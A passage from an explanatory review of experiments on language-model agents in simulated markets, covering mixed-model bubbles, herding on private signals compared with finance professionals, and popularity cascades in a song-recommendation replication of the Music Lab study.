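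Henning and colleagues ran three mixed markets at Caltech, each with four agents from each of their six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them. The third had a noticeable bubble that peaked lower than human bubbles do, and trading picked up near the end, as it does among people. The overall MSE of 5.9 therefore averages two different kinds of market. Three runs are also too few to estimate reliably how often this mix would produce a bubble.

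No model made or lost much money. Average final portfolios ranged from 668.5 units for Grok-2 to 689.6 for Mistral Large, while an agent that never traded could expect about 674. The ranking had little to do with how accurately each model had priced the share in its own market. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose agents had sold the share down to 7 in their own market, finished second with 688.5, while GPT-4o, which had priced it almost correctly, finished fifth with 671.4. Selling readily loses money when the price is 7 but makes money during a bubble, which may explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's success, though with only three runs it could also have been luck.

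Ouyang and Sui instead put two models in each market, with 12 agents per model. The table below compares each model's mispricing in single-model markets with its average mispricing in mixed markets.

| Model | MSE alone | MSE in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 106.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.3 | 29.9 |
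| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.6 | 15.4 |
| Grok 3 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 3.7 |
| Cogito V2 Preview | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 2.0 |

Five of the six models with the worst mispricing in single-model markets did better in mixed markets, while seven of the other eight did worse. Some convergence is inevitable, because both models in a market face the same price. Average mispricing across all fourteen models fell from 25.4 to 19.8, which suggests that mixing calmed the markets slightly. But that drop depends on which models the researchers paired, and they report averages for each model instead of results for each pair.

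Ouyang and Sui describe two patterns among the pairs. In several markets, mispricing was between the levels the two models showed when each traded only with itself. For example, when DeepSeek V3 traded with GPT-4o mini, mispricing was well below GPT-4o mini's usual level. In other markets, mispricing was about as high as the more bubble-prone model's usual level. They suggest that in these cases the speculative agents led the rational ones to overvalue the share.

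The steady agents might instead have sold all their shares. Twelve of them start with a total of 48 shares, and the twelve bubble-prone agents start with a total of 1,200 units of cash, enough to buy all 48 at 25 each. The rules forbid short sales, so once the steady agents have no shares left, they can't push the price down further and the remaining traders set it among themselves. The graduate students in the human markets ran out of shares in the same way.

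A high price in a mixed market is therefore weak evidence that the steady agents changed how they trade. For example, Llama 3.3's typical pricing gap rose from 0.2 in markets without other models to 2.9 in mixed markets, but the variance of portfolio values was only 0.02. Its agents must have traded very little or made nearly identical trades. If they traded very little, they did not join the bubble. Counting the shares that steady agents bought above 14 would show whether they did.

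### Agents with assigned strategies

The models in these studies traded according to their own tendencies. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, instead assigned each agent a strategy, often in a single sentence such as "You are a momentum trader who follows price trends." Other agents were value investors, contrarians, speculators, optimists or market makers. Market makers post both bids and offers and try to profit from the difference.

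The share pays an average dividend of 1.40 and cash earns 5 percent, so the share is worth 1.40 / 0.05 = 28. Unfilled orders carry over from one round to the next, as on a real exchange. Dividends and interest go into a separate account that agents can't use for trading, so the cash available for trading doesn't build up as it did in the Caltech market.

In one scenario, the price starts at 56, twice the share's value, and the agents learn that nobody will ever redeem the shares. Two agents without a special strategy trade with two optimists and two market makers for 15 rounds. Lopez-Lira reports that such markets can produce bubbles or react too little to the fundamental value, depending on the mix of agents. In an example with a speculator, the price fell from 56 to 28 in the first round and was 29 in each of the next two. The speculator correctly calculated the value as 28 and offered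 to sell shares at 29.50.

Opening the market at a price of 56 tests whether traders correct an overpricing that the experimenter created. Traders can fail this test more easily than the usual bubble experiment, in which they have to create the overpricing themselves. Failing is particularly easy when there is no redemption payment to bring the price down.

Lopez-Lira's agents kept to their assigned strategies even when they lost money, which is the more important finding for mixed markets. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, by contrast, stopped trading on fundamental value as soon as it became unprofitable. They probably differed because Saxena and colleagues asked their agents to maximise earnings without specifying how. Lopez-Lira observes that his agents "do not care about money, unless instructed to do so".

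A firm's instructions may therefore matter as much as its choice of model. Agents told to stick to fundamental value could limit trend-following, at least until they run out of shares to sell, while those told to follow momentum could keep buying after a more flexible trader would have stopped. Lopez-Lira also points out that no instruction is best in every market, because its success depends on what everyone else tells their agents.

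### People and machines in the same market

None of these mixed markets included people, although Henning and colleagues at one point call theirs a "mixed LLM-human environment". Apparently no published bubble experiment has had people and language models trade with each other, and Ouyang and Sui list this as an open question.

The market with five Qwen3-14B agents is the closest substitute for a human market, since its bubbles resemble human ones in frequency and size. Its results suggest that a capable model entering a human market might learn to follow the boom instead of stopping it. But human bubbles build more slowly, so a steady model would be under less pressure to switch to following the boom.

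Experiments with simpler computer traders offer some evidence about how people behave in mixed markets. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, tested whether people trade differently when they merely suspect a machine is present. The 216 participants, all men and mostly students, traded in markets of six based on the 1988 design.

One group knew that all the traders were human. Another group also traded only with people but was told that an algorithm might be present. A third group did trade with an algorithm, so that this statement was not deceptive. Before trading, everyone saw a word cloud of how earlier participants thought an algorithm would trade, so that their expectations would be roughly similar.

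Bubbles were clearly smaller when people thought that an algorithm might be present. The researchers put the odds that this suspicion reduced overpricing at 20,000 to 1, though the estimate comes from only 12 markets per group. After two rounds of the whole market, just 13 of the 72 people in that group believed that an algorithm had taken part, so even a fairly weak or fading suspicion seems to have been enough to reduce overpricing.

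Farjam and Kirchkamp offer two possible reasons. People may be less excited when they trade with machines, or they may expect machines to be more rational and so see less chance of reselling at an inflated price. An experiment by Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2014) supports the second explanation. Bubbles were smaller when participants knew that the other traders had also answered questions about how the market works.

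Two other experiments fit this pattern. Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2013) had one person trade with five computer traders that always bought and sold at fundamental value, and no bubbles formed. The person knew the computers' strategy, so the experiment doesn't show whether that knowledge or the computers' trading prevented the bubbles. Grossklags and Schmidt (2006) found that prices followed fundamental value more closely when people knew that software agents were trading.

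*Emotions in hybrid financial markets* (Cominelli, Rho and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. Each market had eight traders, of whom none, four or seven were artificial, and the participants knew how many. Markets with more artificial traders had larger bubbles, even though the people in them had milder emotional reactions, as measured by questionnaires, facial expressions, and heart and skin signals. This suggests that excitement is not the main cause of bubbles.

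The software probably accounts for most of this. Two of the artificial traders were market makers, and the rest were noise traders designed to imitate inexperienced people, much like Duffy and Ünver's artificial traders, which produce bubbles without any human traders. In a market with five noise traders and one person, the price is weak evidence of how the person behaved. The comparison with all-human markets is also weak, because there were only three all-human markets.

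The two results are compatible because expecting a machine can make people more careful, and a machine that trades badly can still create a bubble. Farjam and Kirchkamp suggest reminding human traders that they share the market with algorithms, which is reasonable if the algorithms are as rational as people imagine. With language models, however, the agent might forecast 60 or might drive the price to its ceiling, and the people trading against it could not easily tell which.

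## Trading on private signals: do agents follow the crowd?

The traders in the markets described so far had no private information, so those experiments could not test for herding. Hansen and Lee gave private signals to four language models and compared their choices with those of finance professionals. In their main experiment the agents never herded, partly because most of them gave little weight to the information in other traders' purchases and sales.

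### How a moving price stops a cascade

In the 1992 cascade models, each option had a fixed cost. In *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Avery and Zemsky (1998) studied what happens when the price responds to every trade.

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Traders take turns. Each sees a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, then buys one share, sells one or does nothing. They trade with a market maker, which sets the price to the share's expected value given every trade so far, so the first price is 50.

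If the first trader buys, she must have had a good signal, so the price rises to 70. Suppose the second trader has a bad signal. It cancels the first trader's good signal, so he values the share at 50 and sells it for 70. With a good signal, he would have valued it at 84.5 and bought. His trade therefore reveals his signal, and the next price reflects it.

The same thing happens at any price. If q is the probability that the share is worth 100, given the earlier trades, the price is 100q. A trader with a good signal values the share at

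100 × 0.7q / (0.7q + 0.3(1 − q))

and a trader with a bad signal values it at

100 × 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)).

A trader with a good signal always values the share above the price, and one with a bad signal always values it below, so traders expect to profit by following their own signals. If the price were fixed at 50, two purchases would start a cascade, because a third trader with a bad signal would still value the share at 70 and buy. Here the two purchases raise the price to 84.5, so that trader sells.

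### Why a slow price makes herding profitable

Avery and Zemsky also showed that herding can return when the market maker does not know whether there is news about the share, and so cannot tell whether a purchase reflects news.

In the version experimenters use, news has a 15 percent chance of arriving, and it moves the share's value from 50 to either 0 or 100. Without news, every trader is a noise trader, who buys, sells or does nothing with equal probability. With news, 95 percent of traders are informed. The market maker therefore gives each trade only a 14.25 percent chance (0.15 × 0.95) of coming from an informed trader. But anyone who has received a signal knows there is news, and can put that chance at 95 percent.

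If m is the chance that a trader is informed, each purchase multiplies the odds that the share is worth 100 by

(0.7m + (1 − m)/3) / (0.3m + (1 − m)/3).

This is about 1.17 for the market maker and 2.26 for an informed trader, so the price rises much more slowly than informed traders' estimates. The table below applies the formula, assuming every earlier trader followed their own signal.

| Purchases minus sales | Price, news certain | Value with a bad signal | Price, news uncertain | Value with a bad signal |
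|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 54.0 | 49.2 |
| 2 | 84.5 | 70 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 92.7 | 84.5 | 61.8 | 83.2 |

When news is uncertain and purchases outnumber sales by two, a trader with a bad signal values the share at 68.6 but can buy it for 57.9, so she should ignore her signal and buy. Economists call this optimal herding, because following the others is the most profitable choice given the information in their trades. Suboptimal herding means following the others when one's own signal is the better guide, perhaps because of a cognitive bias or because a fund manager prefers being wrong along with others to being wrong alone.

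If traders act optimally, herding in this market should be temporary. Once traders ignore their signals, their purchases reveal nothing new, but each one still raises the price a little. After three more purchases the price reaches 69.0, just above 68.6, so a trader with a bad signal sells again.

Contrarian trading means trading against the majority whatever one's signal. It is never profitable in this market, but it can be in others. Park and Sgroi (2016), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, found both rational herding and rational contrarian trading among people.

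### The professionals and the agents

In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino (2009) ran both versions of this market with 32 employees of financial institutions in London. According to the trade publication Investment Executive, 47 percent were market analysts and 28 percent were traders. The participants traded in four groups of eight, first in Treatment I, where news was certain to arrive, and then in Treatment II, where it was not.

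Before each trade, every participant stated what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. The computer then picked one participant, revealed that person's signal and carried out the choice they had stated for it. This method detects herding directly, because someone who would buy with either signal is ignoring it. Participants received £70, plus or minus their trading results.

Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic), Llama 3 70B (Meta) and Nova Pro (Amazon). Each session had eight copies of one model and lasted eight periods. The agents saw past trades and their own earlier decisions and reasons. Each model was due to make 256 pairs of choices per treatment (4 sessions × 8 agents × 8 periods). But the researchers reused the same share values and signals for every model, so the results depend on only four random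 draws.

| Choice | Professionals, Treatment I | Agents, Treatment I | Professionals, Treatment II | Agents, Treatment II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade on both signals | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Do nothing on both signals | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
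| Do the opposite of both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee call the first row "rational", although in Treatment II following one's own signal is sometimes a mistake. On this measure the agents scored 61 to 97 percent and the professionals 46 to 51 percent. The third row shows cascade trading, which made up 0 to 9 percent of the agents' choices. The paper puts the professionals' share at around 20 percent, but that figure covers only Treatment I.

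Cascade trading includes both herding, which follows the majority, and contrarian trading, which goes against it. All of the agents' cascade trades were contrarian. Hansen and Lee added simulations to a revised draft in March 2026 to estimate the split for the professionals. In Treatment I, about 5 percent of the professionals' choices were herding and 9 percent were contrarian. Another 5 percent were cascade trades made when purchases and sales were equal, so they were neither. In Treatment II, about 6 percent were herding. The professionals herded more than the agents, but only by about 5 or 6 percentage points.

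These estimates are rough. The simulations put contrarian trading at 2.4 percent of the professionals' choices in Treatment II, but Cipriani and Guarino report in the 2008 working-paper version of their study that it disappeared altogether. Cipriani and Guarino also found less herding than theory predicts. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals herded in only about one in ten of the cases where it would have been profitable.

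Individual models also varied widely around the agents' average. In Treatment I, Llama 3 followed its signals in 98 percent of choices and Claude 3.7 in 71 percent. Nova Pro, at 38 percent, and Claude 3.5, at 37 percent, followed theirs less often than the professionals did.

When Hansen and Lee increased the number of sessions from four to ten, the average rate at which agents followed their signals in Treatment I fell from 61 to 45 percent, almost the same as the professionals' rate. Contrarian trading rose from 9 to 20 percent, almost the same as the professionals' rate of cascade trading. Hansen and Lee say that their main conclusions still hold. The finding that agents don't herd does hold, but the agents no longer followed their signals more often than the professionals did.

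### A rule that ignores other traders

The agents mistakenly ignore the information in earlier trades, which explains much of their behaviour. An agent with a good signal reasons that the share has a 70 percent chance of being worth 100, so it values the share at 70. An agent with a bad signal values it at 30. These values would be right if nobody else had traded, but the agents use them at any price.

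An agent with this rule follows its signals while the price is between 30 and 70. At exactly 70, a good signal offers no profit, so the agent may do nothing. Regardless of its signal, it sells above 70 and buys below 30.

The rule explains much of the difference between the treatments. In Treatment I, the price reaches 70 after one purchase and 84.5 after two, so an agent soon abstains on one of its signals or trades against the majority. In Treatment II, purchases must outnumber sales by six before the price passes 70, which rarely happens in eight periods, so the price usually stayed in the range where the rule leads agents to follow their signals. The agents' rise from 61 to 97 percent is therefore not evidence that they resisted the crowd better in Treatment II.

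Hansen and Lee also tested a market where the price stayed at 50, as in the 1992 models. Agents followed their signals in more than 99 percent of choices, although herding would have been more profitable in over a third of them.

The agents' explanations support this account. Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify the explanations, including its own. In Treatment II, it classified 99 percent of the explanations from both Claude models as valuing the share based on the signal alone, compared with 66 percent for Nova Pro and 4 percent for Llama 3. Hansen and Lee acknowledge in the revised draft that written explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but these explanations match what the agents did.

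In one Treatment I session, the price had fallen to 15.5. An agent reasoned that the share was worth 30 even with a bad signal, so it chose to buy. But the low price already reflected other traders' bad signals, and one more made the share worth only 7.3.

The June 2026 slides give an example from Treatment II in which purchases outnumbered sales by three and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the share at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. The correct values were 96 and 83. With a bad signal, it chose to sell and expected a profit of about 32, when it should have expected a loss of about 21.

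The agents' mistakes in Treatment II are partly understandable. Their instructions explained that the price would adjust as if most traders were noise traders, but left out the 15 and 95 percent figures, so the agents could not calculate exact values. Treatment I was easier because the instructions stated that the price was the share's expected value given past trades. An agent only had to adjust that price for its own signal, instead of starting from 50.

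Llama 3 did not do this calculation, yet it came closest to the best possible play in Treatment I. Its explanations were vaguer and mentioned the market trend more often. Treatment I only requires buying on good news and selling on bad news, so good results there are weak evidence of good reasoning.

Changing the agents' personality or pay had little effect on herding. Agents told to act like typical people, driven partly by greed and fear, followed their signals in 90 percent of Treatment I choices, while those told to be perfectly rational did so in 59 percent. Making the experimental currency worthless, or worth a million pounds a unit, did not produce much herding either.

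### Agents told when to herd

A trading firm would want its agents to maximize profit, so Hansen and Lee tested a version in which the software calculated each round whether herding was optimal and told the agents. In Treatment II, the agents' average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units per choice. They herded in 47 percent of choices, although the software calculated that herding was optimal in 82 percent.

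The results for individual models seem to contradict Hansen and Lee's conclusion that agents are averse to herding even when they know it is profitable. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 ignored their signals every time the software advised it, and Claude 3.7 did so almost every time. Nova Pro was the only exception, making the recommended trade when its signal agreed and doing nothing when its signal disagreed.

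Some of the advice also appears to have been wrong. For three of the models, the software rated herding as optimal in 87.5 percent of choices, which is every round except the first. But a single purchase isn't enough to make herding profitable, as the earlier table shows. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 also made contrarian trades in 6 percent of their choices, although contrarian trading is never optimal in this market. These trades can only have happened in rounds when the software's advice was to "follow the herd".

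The profit of 15 units is probably too high as well. The formula for informed traders' estimates counts every purchase as new evidence, including purchases by agents that were ignoring their signals. When agents herd, this makes the share look more certain to be worth 100 (or 0) than it is. The experiment shows that a short instruction can turn agents that never herd into agents that usually do, but it is less informative about how much they would gain.

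### Red for good news, green for bad

The original experiment used a white signal for good news and a blue one for bad. Replacing these with green for good and red for bad had little effect on the average results. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours, so that red meant good news and green bad, some models failed badly.

Claude 3.5 got every choice wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good news in all the treatments, although the instructions stated what each colour meant. Llama 3 followed its signals in only 3 percent of Treatment II choices, down from 100 percent, and began to herd. One of its agents chose to buy at 99 despite a bad signal, partly because the price had been rising and others had bought.

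The other two models did better. Claude 3.7, which reasoned at length before answering, followed its signals in all of its Treatment II choices and 63 percent of its Treatment I choices. Nova Pro also followed its signals every time in Treatment II, but in Treatment I it followed both signals less than 1 percent of the time and usually made no trade on one of them.

Hansen and Lee suspect that people would make similar mistakes, but no human group has tried the reversed colours in this experiment. They also expect the problem to shrink as models improve, which seems likely given Claude 3.7's results. It is more worrying that all the copies of Claude 3.5 made the same mistake. A professional who misreads a signal trades against colleagues who read it correctly, but copies of one model may all misread it.

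### Would markets of such agents have fewer bubbles?

Hansen and Lee infer that wider use of AI in trading could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding. They describe this as speculative and stress that they did not try to model a realistic market.

The experiment leaves out most of what produces a bubble. Each agent trades once, a formula sets the price, and the payoff depends only on what the share turns out to be worth, so an agent can't buy in the hope of reselling at a higher price. Language models have produced bubbles in markets where they had no private signals to ignore, by following trends or speculating on resale, so an agent that never herds may still join a bubble.

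The March 2026 draft uses simulations of 100 periods to estimate how individual choices affect market prices. Simulated traders made each kind of choice as often as the agents or the professionals had in the experiment. In Treatment II, the median gap between the final price and the share's true value was 0.19 for agents, 0.37 for professionals and 0.04 for agents with advice. The worst of 1,000 runs with advised agents ended with a gap of 99.99, because traders herded on wrong signals and pushed the price to the wrong extreme.

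The result for ordinary agents depends on their choosing the same way at any price. Agents that never value the share above 70 would sell whenever the price was higher, so they could not push the price of a share worth 100 close to 100. Hansen and Lee note that agents behaved similarly in a version of the experiment extended to 20 periods. But herding was optimal in only 37 percent of the Treatment II choices in that test, so purchases and sales were probably about equal most of the time, and the price seldom moved far from 50.

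The extreme failures of the advised agents are doubtful for a different reason. In theory, a herd in this market soon breaks up because the price comes to reflect the information in the first few trades. The simulated herds could last because the formula kept counting each new purchase as evidence.

Hansen and Lee also suggest that agents' reliance on private information could make traders' reactions more varied. It has this effect in the experiment because each trader receives a separate signal. In practice, as the revised draft notes, firms may use AI to interpret the news in the first place, which would make their signals more alike.

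If eight traders have independent signals that are each right 70 percent of the time, the chance that most of them are wrong at once is about 6 percent. If all eight rely on one model's equally accurate reading of the news, the chance that all of them are wrong is 30 percent. In Treatment I, their eight matching purchases would push the price to 99.9, as if eight people had reached the same conclusion independently. None of these traders would be herding, because each would be following its own signal.

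## Cascades without a price: popularity counts, ratings and majorities

In Hansen and Lee's main experiment, the agents herded less than finance professionals did, but each purchase raised the price for the next buyer. Many of the things people copy don't get more expensive as they become popular. A song costs the same to download whether ten people or ten thousand have chosen it, and agreeing with an analyst's rating is free. When language models pick songs and can see what earlier agents recommended, they follow the crowd, and most follow it more than people do. The evidence that popularity affects their financial choices is much weaker.

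### The Music Lab

The human benchmark comes from a 2006 paper by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads show how appealing each song was without social influence. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. To watch the same market play out eight times, the researchers split this second group into eight separate "worlds" that all started with zero downloads, and showed each participant the counts from their own world only.

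They ran the whole experiment twice. The first time, the website arranged the songs at random in a grid. The second time, it listed them in order of downloads, which made the popular songs harder to miss.

Visible counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger with the ordered list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the others. Salganik and colleagues call this pattern "reminiscent of (but not identical to)" an information cascade, because in the standard cascade people choose between two options, one of which is right.

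### The same experiment with 168,480 agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models. They used the music generator Suno to make 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned about them or their popularity in training. The agents read the titles and lyrics but heard no music.

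Each agent had one turn. Its instructions gave it a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite music genres. It picked four of the 48 song titles, read the lyrics, and said yes or no to recommending each song to others. Each yes added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

For each model, the researchers ran one independent world of 1,440 agents, which saw no counts, and 16 worlds of 720 agents each, which saw the counts beside the titles. In eight of the 16, the titles appeared in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, they appeared in order of their counts (strong influence). All the agents in a world ran on the same model.

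### Measuring a runaway cascade

A song's market share is its fraction of all the recommendations in its world. Hashemi and colleagues measure how far a world has moved from independent judgement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where p is a song's share in the influence world, q is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all the songs:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The result is zero if the two sets of shares match. It is largest when most of the market goes to songs that few independent agents recommended.

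Unpredictability measures how much songs' market shares differ between the influence worlds. It is the difference in a song's market share between two worlds, averaged over every pair of worlds and then over all the songs.

Suppose there are only two songs, each with half of the recommendations in the independent world, and three influence worlds.

| World | Share of song A | Share of song B | KL divergence |
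|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |

Song A's share is the same in worlds 1 and 2 but differs by 0.6 in world 3, so the average difference across the three pairs of worlds is (0 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.4. Song B gives the same figure, so unpredictability is 0.4. If song A had won in all three worlds, the KL divergence would be unchanged but unpredictability would be zero. Divergence alone could therefore mean that the counts shifted everyone's choices in the same way each time, whereas high unpredictability means that early accidents decided the winner.

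### How far the agents followed the counts

All 13 models diverged significantly from their own independent choices. On average, the divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that answer without reasoning first diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

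Under strong influence, the eight models without reasoning had an average KL divergence of 1.62. This is roughly the divergence that would result if songs that together received a fifth of the recommendations in the independent world received all of them. The equivalent share is about three-fifths for the five reasoning models and about three-quarters for people.

Unpredictability for the models without reasoning averaged 0.029 under strong influence and 0.003 in the independent world. With 48 songs, the maximum is 2/48, or 0.042, which would require a different song to take every recommendation in each world. At 0.029, about 70 percent of the recommendations in a typical world would have to move to other songs to match another world's shares, even though both worlds had the same songs, model and instructions.

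The gap between models and people depends a lot on the measure. The models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people, but the reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. Inequality between songs, measured by the Gini coefficient (zero if all songs are equally popular and close to one if a single song has all the popularity), rose less among reasoning models than among people.

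"Nine times" is therefore the most dramatic of several possible figures, and the KL formula may have inflated it. The models' independent choices were more unequal than people's, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.45 compared with 0.19, so some songs must have had tiny independent shares. Because the formula divides by that share, a song that almost no agent would choose alone adds a lot to the divergence if it becomes popular. Human downloads were spread more evenly, so their divergence was less prone to this inflation.

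### Early leaders and self-correction

The study also tested how well the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted everyone else's. The table below shows correlations between songs' market shares. The capability score is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of agentic tasks, coding, problem-solving and scientific reasoning.

| Population | Reasoning | Capability score | Correlation with independent choices, weak | Correlation with independent choices, strong | First 30 with later choices, strong |
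|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 48 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 39 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 35 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 24 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 21 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 19 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 19 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | No | 14 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
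| GPT-4o | No | 11 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 7 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 6 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| People | | | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted the later ones almost perfectly, while the songs' independent appeal predicted hardly anything. The high figures for the strongest models are less alarming, because copies of one model share their tastes. GPT-5's first 30 agents would probably resemble the later ones even if no agent saw any counts.

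People's early choices had less lasting influence when the songs were in random order. The first 30 participants' downloads had a correlation of 0.32 with later downloads, while the songs' independent appeal had a correlation of 0.74. Among agents under the same weak influence, early downloads predicted later downloads better than independent appeal did for every model except GPT-5.

Human markets also tended to correct themselves. Popularity moved closer to independent appeal between the first and second halves of the experiment in 15 of the 16 human worlds. *Leading the Herd astray*, a later study by Salganik and Watts, was a much harder test of this because it inverted the popularity counts, so the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the best songs eventually recovered.

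The language models showed no such consistent recovery. Under strong influence, the average change between the two halves was close to zero, with some worlds moving towards independent appeal and others away from it. For models such as Gemini 3 Flash, this may partly be because there was less to correct, but that can't explain the models whose popular songs had little to do with independent appeal. Hashemi and colleagues point out that correction might still occur in a sequence of more than 720 agents.

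Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for the models without reasoning didn't reduce the average divergence, which rose slightly from 1.62 to 1.75. An agent still has to choose first, and later agents may follow the early leader more consistently at a lower temperature.

### Are more capable models safer?

Models with higher capability scores tended to herd less. The rank correlation between capability score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. The rank correlation between capability score and unpredictability relative to the independent world was about −0.7 in both conditions.

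This looks different from the forecasting markets, where Saxena and colleagues suspected that models of middling capability were the most prone to bubbles. Reasoning also had the opposite effect there, as switching it on made Qwen3-14B produce bubbles. A plausible explanation is that forecasters earned more by joining a trend, so a model that reasoned more had an incentive to join. The song-choosing agents earned nothing by agreeing with each other.

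The song experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability, because the reasoning models had an average capability score of 32 and the others 11. Neither reasoning nor higher capability guarantees that a model will stay close to its independent choices. GPT-5 nano reasons before answering but diverged more than some models that don't, and GPT-4o diverged less than DeepSeek-V3.1, even though DeepSeek-V3.1 scored almost twice as high on capability.

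Testing a model directly may be more reliable than using its score. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents on a social network that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. The researchers measured how a single agent's willingness to share changed with this number, and used the result to predict how far posts would spread in full simulations, including how many initial sharers it took to set off a large cascade. Predictions that ignored this number failed. A developer could therefore learn a good deal about how a group of agents will behave by testing one agent, provided the test shows that agent what the others are doing.

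### Why the human comparison is only qualitative

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a rough benchmark because they changed the task in several ways to suit language models. For example, people listened to songs, while agents read lyrics. Someone who has just heard a song knows whether they enjoyed it, which gives them a stronger reason to ignore a download count than an agent could get from 150 words of text.

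People also downloaded songs for themselves, whereas agents decided whether to recommend songs to others. Earlier recommendations are reasonable evidence of what other people will like, so an agent that took them into account wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The human participants had their own tastes, but an agent's taste came from a persona one or two lines long. Telling an agent to be a pop fan from a particular country doesn't specify which of 48 pop lyrics that fan would prefer.

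The strong-influence comparison also probably makes people look more susceptible to popularity than they are. Even when the list was in random order, people tended to pick songs near the top, while most of the models picked about equally from all positions, so some of the human response to the ordered list was a response to position. The reported ratios imply that ordering the list more than tripled human divergence and raised the models' divergence by about 65 percent. Showing agents and people the most popular songs at the bottom of the list would separate the effect of popularity from that of position.

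No human group has yet done the agents' version of the task. Comparisons between the 13 models are therefore much more reliable than comparisons with people, since all the models read the same songs under the same rules.

### Why agents follow counts but not trades

These results don't contradict Hansen and Lee's, because the agents faced different decisions. In a market, an agent that copies earlier buyers pays the price they have pushed up, whereas a song with 500 recommendations costs no more than a song with none.

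But the missing price can't be the whole explanation, because Hansen and Lee's agents also kept to their own signals in a version where the price never moved. It probably matters more that they had a private signal and knew it was right 70 percent of the time. The song-choosing agents had no signal of known accuracy, so when they chose between titles like "Velvet Web" and "Plastic Moons", the recommendation count was the most informative thing they could see.

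Picking a popular title at that stage is hardly herding in the strict sense, because the agent has almost no information of its own to ignore. The choice of what to read seems to account for part of the cascade. When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tests models with signals of known accuracy and no price. Nine models each received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, then chose between two options. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a higher weight means the model relied on the source too much.

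In an investment task where every clue and adviser was right 70 percent of the time, the models gave too little weight to both the clues and the advisers. In a legal task where they were right only 55 percent of the time, the models gave the advisers a weight of more than 1.55 and their own clue a weight of 0.81. With those weights, a single adviser outweighs the model's own contrary clue, although under Bayes' rule the two would cancel out.

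This fits the idea that models lean on others when their own information is poor. However, the subject changed along with the accuracy, so the models may have deferred to legal experts for reasons unrelated to weak evidence. Running the investment task at 55 percent accuracy would settle this. It would also be a useful test for finance, where a signal that is right 70 percent of the time would be exceptionally good.

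### Agreeing with an analyst

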